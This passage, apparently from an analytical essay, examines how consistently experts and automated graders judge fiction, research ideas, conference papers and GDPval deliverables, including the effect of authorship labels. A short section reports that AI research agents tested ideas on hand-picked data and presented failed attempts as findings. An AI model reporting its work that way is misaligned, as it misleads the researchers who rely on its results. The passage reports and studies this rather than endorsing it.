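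For subtext, the four pass rates of 2.8%, 5.6%, 11.1% and 88.9% give a kappa of 0.65, compared with the published 0.66. The average over all 14 tests is 0.40, compared with the published 0.41. The writers agreed that the *New Yorker* stories were better than the AI ones, and that some models were better than others, but on most tests they seem to have hardly agreed about which stories from the same source were better. Originality of theme is the clearest exception. Smaller gaps between the last two columns mean little, because with only 48 stories each kappa has a sampling error of about 0.08.

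Agreement about sources was enough to show that the models of 2023 were far behind, but it gives less reason to trust the test on several strong models whose stories are much alike. Hopkins and colleagues' judges of landing pages similarly agreed on the best model but not on which of its pages were best.

Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend counting how many of the 14 tests a story passes, because two experts' totals correlated at 0.69. That is high for single judges; the fiction writers in Kaufman and colleagues' research reached about 0.55. But the *New Yorker* stories passed 11.9 tests on average and the AI stories between 1.2 and 4.2, and a gap that wide would produce a high correlation even if the experts agreed on little else. The tests also overlap, though nobody measured how much. A judge who dislikes a story may fail it on pacing, ending and character alike, which makes the total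 closer to one general opinion than to 14 separate ones.

The three models also graded the stories, and their kappas with the majority of the experts averaged between −0.01 and 0.04. A grader that passed every *New Yorker* story and failed every AI story would have done far better on tests such as subtext. So these early models missed even the large difference between the *New Yorker* and AI stories, which produced most of the agreement among the experts.

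Readers can recognise a quality even when a written rubric fails to capture it, which fits the writers' agreement on subtext. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can convey about 1,200 concepts to each other. One model labelled texts according to a concept, and another had to work out the instruction from the labels. The models conveyed simple patterns well, such as a joke with a surprise at the end. Concepts bound up with social identity, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain difficult even for much larger models. Yet people agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that the models conveyed poorly.

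Short texts give judges less to go on. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long, on six qualities. Half the texts were by people and half by GPT-3.5. Each rating was a whole number from 1 to 3, and the average of the five became the ground truth for testing AI graders. Modarres and colleagues describe the raters' consistency by correlating each rater with that average. This flatters the panel, because every rater's own scores are part of the average. If $r$ is the correlation between two raters and there are $k$ of them, the expected figure is

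$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}}$$

so five raters with nothing in common would still correlate with their average at about 0.45.

The seven AI graders' scores correlated with the human averages at about 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. Modarres and colleagues conclude that models are poor judges of the more subjective qualities. Noise in the human scores could also lower these correlations, but probably not as far as 0.07. If the averages for attractiveness had a reliability of just 0.5, a perfect grader could still reach a correlation of 0.71.

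### Imitations of named authors

The judges of the 48 stories were not supposed to know which ones AI had written, but they often guessed correctly. After each group of stories, they were asked whether each one was by an experienced writer, an amateur or an AI, and they attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI. They judged 3.6 groups on average, so from the second group onwards they knew they would be asked this. One judge had begun to recognise two of the models the way a reader recognises authors. Others had noticed recurring words such as "tendrils" and "inky", or paragraphs that ended with a summary.

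Chakrabarty and colleagues ask whether their experts were detecting AI or just poor writing. They note that the experts' complaints often matched the tests, but they also list habits that set AI apart from amateur writers, such as moralising and lofty, superficial imagery. They lean cautiously towards the view that experts can tell AI writing from poor human writing. Some of the complaints depended on having read other AI stories. An "inky sky" is harmless in one story and irritating only when it appears in many. An editor with a pile of AI submissions has good reason to mind this repetition, though someone who reads a single story wouldn't notice it.

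A later experiment came closer to separating the two. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which award the highest degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

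For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, paired each with a description of its content, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They left out the original passage that the writers and the model would later imitate.

Readers then saw one human and one AI passage, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the original as well and chose the passage closer to its style. Three of the MFA writers and 19 to 21 college-educated readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work, and the other readers came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

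Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The ratio compares the odds that readers chose the AI passage with the odds that they chose the human one. In a two-way choice one side's win is the other's loss, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. The AI's win rate, $p$, is therefore

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1 + \sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 means a win rate of 74%, not eight wins for every loss. Likewise, the paper's "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing were majorities of less than three to one.

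| | Prompted AI, style | Prompted AI, quality | Fine-tuned AI, style | Fine-tuned AI, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers: AI win rate | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers: AI win rate | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |
| MFA writers: kappa | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| General readers: kappa | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Professional writers preferred human writing to the prompted AI's, but preferred the AI's after fine-tuning, for both style and quality. The evidence for this reversal is much stronger for style than for quality, where the 95% confidence interval for the AI's win rate runs from about 52% to 63%. General readers already slightly preferred the prompted AI's writing, and after fine-tuning they preferred the AI's by a wider margin than the writers did.

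The writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that the writers' agreement increased after fine-tuning, but it increased only on quality and fell slightly on style. The writers sometimes gave the same reasons, too. Two of the three who judged one passage objected to its metaphor about uncooked spaghetti.

Although general readers agreed little with one another, their average judgment was about as reliable as the writers'. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.62 for 19 general readers judging the quality of prompted AI and about 0.68 for three writers. But the two panels preferred opposite sides, and as with Kaufman and colleagues' poets and students, a publisher can't use reliability to decide which panel to believe.

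The comparison was not quite even. The fine-tuned model was trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had only 20 excerpts, though no time limit. The researchers regenerated AI passages that left out required content or copied the original, and used GPT-4o to correct errors of grammar and logic. The writers were also imitating another author, so the result is little evidence of how their own fiction would have fared.

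The results for individual authors are also weak evidence of expert opinion, because they pool experts with general readers, who supplied 21 of every 24 verdicts. In these pooled results, readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors.

### Quality or recognisable AI style

Fine-tuning also made the AI passages much harder to recognise. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removed the quirks that had put the writers off.

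Part of their evidence is that the writers were less likely to choose a prompted passage if it had a higher Pangram score. But Pangram scored nearly every human passage close to 0 and nearly every prompted AI passage close to 1, so its score was almost the same thing as authorship. Its estimated effects on the log-odds of being chosen (−1.85 for style and −2.01 for quality) are almost identical to the logarithms of the odds ratios for AI authorship (−1.83 and −2.04). The score therefore adds little to the finding that the writers preferred human passages, and it can't explain that preference.

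The analysis of clichés is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers independently removed any they thought were not clichés. The density of the clichés that both researchers kept accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the writers' choices. Adding two other features of the prose raised the share to 25.4%, which left about three quarters of the link unexplained.

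Clichés don't easily show whether the writers were penalizing AI writing or bad writing, because they are both a sign of AI and a fault in anyone's prose. Another finding is similarly ambiguous: the correlation between the writers' verdicts on quality and on style fell from 0.64 to 0.39 after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the writers had noticed a general "AI-ness" in the prompted passages and marked them down for it on both questions. But a passage full of stale metaphors would also deserve to lose on both, because it is bad writing and a bad imitation of a good author.

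The experiment shows that the writers don't reject everything a language model writes. It can't show whether they disliked the prose or its presumed author, because fine-tuning changed both the words and how recognisable they were as AI writing. Separating the two would require giving readers the same text while varying who they believe wrote it.

### The same words under another label

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, in English translation. The book, published in French in 1947, retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They then asked 556 people to compare five pairs each and choose the version that better fitted the named style, such as a dream or Cockney slang. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped.

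Without names, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. This fell to 47.8% with the true names and rose to 61.5% with the names swapped. Swapping the true names therefore changed the result by 13.7 percentage points, about twice the 7.5-point effect of showing the true names instead of none.

The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some of the shift may be due to Queneau's fame rather than to his being human. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the neutral labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", using only AI models as judges, and found much the same bias.

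An author label may sway people less when they can check the work themselves. One of the exercises forbids the letter e, but GPT-4's version contained it nine times. Six of 33 people chose that version when they thought Queneau had written it, compared with 12 of 31 who knew it was GPT-4's, so Queneau's name, if anything, made people less likely to choose it. With about 30 people per group, results for a single exercise are too uncertain to support a general rule.

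The AI judges were much easier to sway. Across 13 models, swapping the names moved the result by 34.3 points, and every model shifted more than the human average. In explaining their choices, the models often cited the same feature as a strength under one name and a flaw under the other. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the text carried his name and called them excessive when it carried GPT-4's. Replacing human judges with an automated grader to avoid prejudice may therefore increase it, unless the grader can't tell who wrote each text.

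A larger effect appears in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 696 people to rate ten poems, five by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT in the style of such poets. They told a third of the participants that people had written all the poems, a third that AI had, and the rest nothing. On a seven-point scale, participants who were told the poems were by AI rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower on average than those who were told the poems were by people. Yet ChatGPT's poems scored 1.05 points higher than the real poets' work.

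Porter and Machery think their readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence. In a separate experiment, 1,634 people guessed the authorship of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), Davis, who is a computer scientist and not a poet, is more critical of AI poetry than these readers were.

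Haverals and Martin cite similar experiments with music, paintings and journalism, so the effect is well established for ordinary audiences. It is less certain for professional judges. Porter and Machery's participants were not experts, and nine in ten of those in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. Haverals and Martin's 13.7-point figure combines all their participants, so it doesn't show how trained writers would respond.

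It isn't clear whether expertise reduces or increases bias against AI writing. Professionals see more in the text, so they may rely less on the label, as people did when they could look for the letter e. But a novelist whose income is at stake may resent AI more than a casual reader does. If the MFA writers had recognised every prompted passage and reacted to it as Haverals and Martin's participants reacted to a true label, their choices would have moved by 7.5 points. Their actual choices fell 23 points short of an even split on quality, so that much prejudice would explain about a third of the gap. A direct test would give professional writers the same passages with true labels, false labels and no labels.

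### Why a shared prejudice looks like reliability

The earlier worked example had a variance of 30 between works and 60 for taste and noise. Suppose that half the works are by AI and are as good on average as the human works, but every judge recognises them and deducts 10 points from each. This adds a variance of 25 (10² × ½ × ½), which counts as a difference between works because every judge makes the same deduction.

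| | No prejudice | Shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one judge | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Reliability of ten judges | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| One judge's correlation with true quality | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Ten judges' correlation with true quality | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The prejudiced judges agree with each other more but are right less often. A larger panel widens this gap between agreement and accuracy, because averaging removes the judges' individual differences but not the deduction they share. In an experiment described by Hennessey and colleagues, undergraduates rated collages after being given true or false ages for the people who made them. They also agreed well, even though their beliefs about age shifted all their scores.

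A prejudice against AI writing raises agreement among judges only if they share it and apply it to the same works. If only half of them recognise AI prose, marking it down adds to their disagreement. If the AI works really are worse, as the stories of 2023 almost certainly were, marking them down may do little harm to the ranking while still exaggerating the gap between human and AI work.

The choice of statistic also matters. The writers who judged the 48 stories scored each one separately, so any shared reaction to AI prose raised their kappas. In the imitation experiment, each pair contained one human passage and one AI passage. If Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each verdict as a vote for the human or the AI, a general preference for human writing would raise raw agreement but not kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from the judges' overall preferences. For example, two writers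 who independently chose the human passage at random 73% of the time would agree on 61% of pairs and have a kappa of zero.

The writers' kappa of 0.67 on the quality of fine-tuned passages is therefore the best evidence here that professionals can agree about particular pieces of AI writing. A general bias for or against AI would not produce this agreement. Pangram could barely distinguish these passages from human ones, though no one reports whether the writers could.

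## Researchers judging ideas before and after they are carried out

Unlike judgments of a short story, expert judgments of a research idea can be checked later, because someone can carry out the idea and see whether it works. A team at Stanford University did this with ideas from people and from a language model. Their two studies are a rare test of predictive validity, or how well expert scores agree with later success.

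### Human and AI research ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to propose new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy, and had ten days. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates to leave about 200, and ranked those. Reviewers saw its top-ranked ideas and a second set that Si picked by hand from the same pool.

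All the proposals followed one template, with headings such as motivation, method and experiment plan. A language model then rewrote them in a uniform style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right only half the time. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have marked ideas down for sounding like AI, as the MFA writers may have done with prompted fiction. But the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words against 902 for the human ones, and the extra detail may have made them look more thorough.

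Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average, the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81 and the human ideas 4.84. The difference in novelty held whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Human ideas scored slightly higher for feasibility, but that difference could easily be chance. The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10).

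The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 people, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI ideas, by contrast, were the best of thousands of attempts.

The reviewers agreed little about individual ideas. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, took the ideas that one half placed in the top and bottom quarters, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed in 56.1% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same calculation for 1,200 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, gave 71.9%. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.12 and 0.42 between the two halves. Much of the difference is probably due to papers containing results, which proposals lack.

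Si and colleagues also cite a figure of 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021, another leading conference. That figure seems to come from comparing whole committees' decisions to accept or reject a paper, so it is not very comparable to the 56.1%, which comes from comparing halves of a small group of reviewers.

### Two committees for the same paper

Peer review of conference papers is a useful comparison for judging design and writing, because reviewers assess originality and importance as well as correctness. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, each of which assigned at least three reviewers to every paper. Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the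 other accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, compared with 35.1% if they had decided at random. The 23.0% is slightly low because it includes, as agreements, 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the reviews. Without those papers, it is 26.6%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with 77% expected by chance.

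NeurIPS is unlikely to be a special case. In *The Review Lottery* (2026), a simulation based on ICLR reviews came close to the 2021 rate of disagreement. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) also cites repeated reviews of grant applications in which the outcome depended on who reviewed them.

The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. With three reviewers per paper on each committee, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.3 for a single machine-learning researcher. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses a similar figure, 0.34, from a meta-analysis. The graphic designers who judged lettering in Jeffries's study were about as reliable, with values between 0.25 and 0.36.

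Cortes and Lawrence arrive at a higher figure. Their model splits each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's severity and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper, with variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. They conclude that, after allowing for severity, half of the variation in reviewers' scores is subjective. But no reviewer scored the same paper twice, so the remainder combines the reviewer's taste with noise that would vary from one occasion to another. A single-reviewer reliability of 0.50 would also make the averages of two groups of three reviewers correlate at 0.75, well above the 0.55 they measured. This is probably because reviewers on the same committee could discuss the paper, and so agreed more with each other than with outsiders. In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous.

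Beygelzimer and colleagues showed each committee's senior members what the other committee had written and received responses about 99 of the disputed papers. The members called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Some disputes were about how much a contribution mattered. Others arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, so they weren't a matter of taste or mood.

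The committees agreed least on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers to highlight with a talk and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Experts picking the best of several excellent AI outputs may have the same difficulty.

More consistent committees would not necessarily have made better choices. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, so they compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones, much as Hodgson's wine judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

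The narrower range of scores among accepted papers may explain part of the contrast. Citations also measure influence more than quality. Still, this test avoids one problem with following the winners of a piano competition. All the accepted papers benefited from acceptance, so acceptance can't explain why some did better than others.

### Carrying out the ideas

Research ideas allow a more direct test. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. The researchers named their preferred topics and each received an idea at random, without knowing whether it came from a person (19 ideas) or AI (24 ideas). The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the core method, and they spent an average of 103 hours before submitting their code and a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the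 projects blind.

| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. Careless execution of the AI ideas doesn't seem to be the reason, because reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for faithfulness to the original proposal. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on every measure after execution. But when each idea counts once, none of these differences is statistically significant, so the evidence that the AI ideas turned out worse is weak.

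Luck probably exaggerated the drop on some measures. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas led by 0.4 to 0.5 points for expected effectiveness, but among the 43 ideas that people carried out, the lead was 1.17 points. Unusually high scores from a noisy panel tend to fall when a second panel judges the same thing. If the lead had matched the full study's, the AI ideas' extra drop in effectiveness would have been a little over one point instead of 1.8. The extra drop in novelty, also about one point, doesn't have this problem, because the initial lead in novelty was typical.

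Si and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reviewers' comments. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that an idea would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". After execution, nearly all of them considered the results, and one noted that an AI idea had done little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers also criticised high computing costs, unusual measures of success and missing comparisons with established methods. Si and colleagues write that reviewers had almost entirely overlooked such weaknesses in the proposals. This is slightly overstated, since reviewers in the first study had already criticised some AI ideas for their cost and missing comparisons.

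Some flaws appeared only when someone tried to follow the plan. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Another had excited reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an automated grader instead, and a reviewer then complained that no human had checked the results. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automated one for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but the main findings stayed the same when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

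The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less new. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they saw the method in concrete form, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of the whole project.

### What a proposal can show

Within each group, overall scores before and after execution hardly correlated, at 0.16 for the human ideas and −0.09 for the AI ideas. The first reviews were too noisy for this to establish that experts can't tell good ideas from bad ones. Scores from half-panels correlated at about 0.12, which implies a reliability of about 0.21 for the full panel. If the later reviews had a reliability of 0.65, as conference reviewing suggests for four or five reviewers, the observed correlation would be only about 0.37 even if the first reviewers' shared opinion had predicted the outcome perfectly.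 With groups of 19 and 24 ideas, that is hard to tell from zero.

Noise matters less in the comparison between AI and human ideas because that comparison averages over many ideas. But the reviewers as a group overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones.

A designer who judges a mock-up also has to imagine the missing work, such as whether a layout will survive real product names and photographs. If judges overrated every mock-up by the same amount, the ranking would still be right, but it could be wrong if the gap between how good the work looks and how well it turns out differs between AI and human work. Si and colleagues found that people planned more feasible experiments than the AI system did, perhaps because researchers are used to carrying out their own plans. These ideas all concerned prompting methods, so the size of the gap in design is unknown. It should be smaller for a finished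 poster, because the client can already see much of what they are buying.

A description contains some information about how an idea will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes an AI system that read pairs of research ideas and picked the one that worked better 77% of the time. Experts may also know when they are guessing. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts correctly predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments only about 20% of the time, but their accuracy was 80% on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% on those they considered least predictable. Judges of early designs could likewise report how much of their score depends on things they can't yet see.

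When software can carry out ideas, researchers can test them instead of predicting whether they will succeed. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes systems that automatically carry out ideas for training language models and use the results to guide the search for better ones.

### The average expert or each expert

Hirota and colleagues had no later outcomes for their AI-written product ideas, each based on a patent. Their automated grader usually matched an expert better when it was shown that expert's own past scores, and one example illustrates why. The idea was to use a patented method of customising screens for electronic medical records. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, as did a grader shown that expert's past scores. A grader shown other experts' scores gave it a 4. Both graders described the idea in much the same way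 but applied different standards for what counts as innovative.

Across all the ideas, though, innovativeness was the only criterion on which other experts' scores better predicted which ideas an expert would place in the upper half. The experts also agreed fairly well on innovativeness, with alphas of 0.33 for ideas in language technology and 0.46 in materials chemistry. If experts share a standard, a grader can learn it almost as well from another expert's scores.

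For technical validity, the experts' alphas were −0.03 and −0.28 in the same two fields, yet the grader did much better when given the expert's own past scores. Hirota and colleagues take this as a sign that the experts had different but consistent standards. But the criterion is whether a patented technology could support a prototype or a finished product. If two experts consistently disagree about that, at least one of them is probably making the same mistake repeatedly.

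Imitating each expert preserves such mistakes, and averaging the experts' judgments reduces the mistakes without removing them. Building the prototypes would show which experts were right. Until then, a company that wants to know which products will work should give more weight to experts whose earlier predictions came true.

### Judges who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges who had already attempted the task. They gave the central research question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to computing for experiments. The two papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear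 rejections.

The authors found the agents' first hypotheses promising and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and presented the failures as findings. One author described the step from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion as "a huge leap". In the Stanford follow-up, experienced researchers carried out the AI ideas, so the study tested the ideas themselves. Here the agents did everything, and most of the failure came after the idea stage.

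Someone who has spent months on a question can spot a weak answer more easily than a conference reviewer with a few hours. But they may also prefer their own approach, and these authors knew that AI had written the papers. There were also too few judges to give a useful estimate of their reliability. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems and add that some of their own group are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study.

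The two rejections are nevertheless fairly well supported. Both papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers also raised many of the authors' objections, but it was more lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject". This agreement is limited evidence that the AI reviewer can judge research, because both papers were poor and it never recommended acceptance. The study can't show whether it would have recognised a good paper.

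## GDPval: professionals comparing AI work with a colleague's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI systems on everyday professional tasks, such as preparing a price quote or a nursing care plan. People in the same occupation then compare the result with a colleague's work. The benchmark covers 44 mainly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a human expert produced for it. The published tasks take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

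To grade an AI system, another expert in the occupation reads the request and files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. In the original study, each model attempted every published task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human deliverable, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so testing one model required roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

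All nine comparisons for a task used the same human deliverable. A weak deliverable therefore helped every model, and a model's score depends partly on which professionals did the work and how hard they tried.

Few of the tasks are creative in the usual sense. Patwardhan and colleagues' poster on *GDPval* lists five media occupations, including film and video editors and audio and video technicians, which supply 25 of the 220 published tasks. The agreement figures therefore mainly describe judgments of reports, spreadsheets and slides. Design still matters in many of these. In one task, a golf club's concierge must produce a guide to taking reservations that is "professionally branded" and works in print and on screen.

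### Accuracy and appearance

Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts often considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the 2025 results and stood out for its document formatting and slide layout. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human ones. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but scored lower and lost mainly because of formatting errors.

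Some of these errors were hard to miss, such as the stray black squares in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often. The same prompt also included instructions to check the work for correctness and avoid padding, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

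Brand and Burnham (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that little is known about what OpenAI did to make experts judge as a paying customer would, rather than by superficial characteristics. The experts may have looked past these, since an hour is long enough to check a spreadsheet and their most common reason for preferring the human work was that the AI system had not fully followed the instructions. But that finding relies on the experts' own explanations, and people can justify a first impression after the fact.

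Formatting problems aren't always superficial either, since a customer would also reject a report full of black squares. It is harder to choose between a handsome slide deck with a wrong total and a plain one with the right total. Researchers could test how experts handle this by planting known faults, as Deng and colleagues did. They could put the same error into a polished deliverable and a plain one, and see how often the experts catch it in each.

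Experts may also have recognised the AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, which they acknowledge could reveal the model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Si and colleagues rewrote all their research proposals in a uniform style to address this problem, but restyling a slide deck would remove part of what the expert is supposed to judge. If experts mark down work they recognise as AI-made, as ordinary readers did in the authorship-label experiments, their scores will be biased and they may also agree with each other more.

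### How often the experts agree

Each verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the expert prefers the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are two experts' scores for the same AI deliverable, their agreement is

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of experts. Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a tie and a win as half, and a win and a loss as none. On this measure the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. That figure leaves out 12 tasks that the grader often couldn't handle, such as those that need internet access.

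In a separate check, Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version and asked other experts how bad they were. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. This is consistent with experts disagreeing on 29% of comparisons. In about half of those disagreements, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first expert would prefer the human work and the second the AI work. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of the time, and 14.5 out of 61 is 24%. However, the answer options referred to the original expert's verdict, which may have made some people reluctant to contradict it.

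The new experts rated another 29% of the losing deliverables as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic for errors such as insulting a customer or giving a wrong diagnosis. They considered the rest, nearly half, usable but weaker than the human version.

The 70.8% agreement rate is not corrected for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues considered Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which do correct for it, less suitable because the GDPval scores are ordered. But both measures have versions for ordered scores, and Hodgson used one of these versions for wine medals.

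A rough correction is possible with made-up but plausible proportions, which do not come from the paper. Suppose experts prefer the AI work 40% of the time, call a tie 15% of the time and prefer the human work 45% of the time. Two experts who gave verdicts at random in these proportions would contradict each other completely in 36% of cases (2 × 0.40 × 0.45). In another 25.5% (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), only one of them would call a tie, which costs half a point. Their agreement by chance would be

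$$1 - 0.36 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.255) \approx 0.51$$

and so the chance-corrected agreement is (0.708 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.40. Peng and colleagues' designers reached about 0.25, but they were choosing between app screens, which offer less to check than a price quote does. If the automated grader gives verdicts in the same proportions, its corrected agreement with experts is about 0.30. Five percentage points sound like little, but they are a quarter of the experts' agreement beyond chance.

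Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that these models' work was easier to tell apart from human work and less likely to win. Experts need little skill to reject work that is missing half of what the client asked for. But raw agreement also rises simply because the results are lopsided. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two experts who each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases. The real experts agreed in 71% of cases on average, so a rise to 78% would not be evidence of better judgment.

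### What a perfect grader would score

Patwardhan and colleagues describe their automated grader as "only 5% below" the experts' 71% agreement with each other. A grader could be right more than 71% of the time, because when it disagrees with an expert, the expert may be wrong.

A simple model, again not from the paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose each comparison has a true answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently finds the true answer with probability $q$. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

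$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.71$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.82$, so each expert is right 82% of the time. A grader that is right with probability $g$ then agrees with an expert with probability

$$gq + (1-g)(1-q)$$

A perfect grader has a $g$ of 1 and agrees with experts 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time has a $g$ of 0.75.

| | Right | Agrees with one expert | Agrees with the majority of three other experts |
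|---|---|---|---|
| Automated grader | 75% | 66% | 71% |
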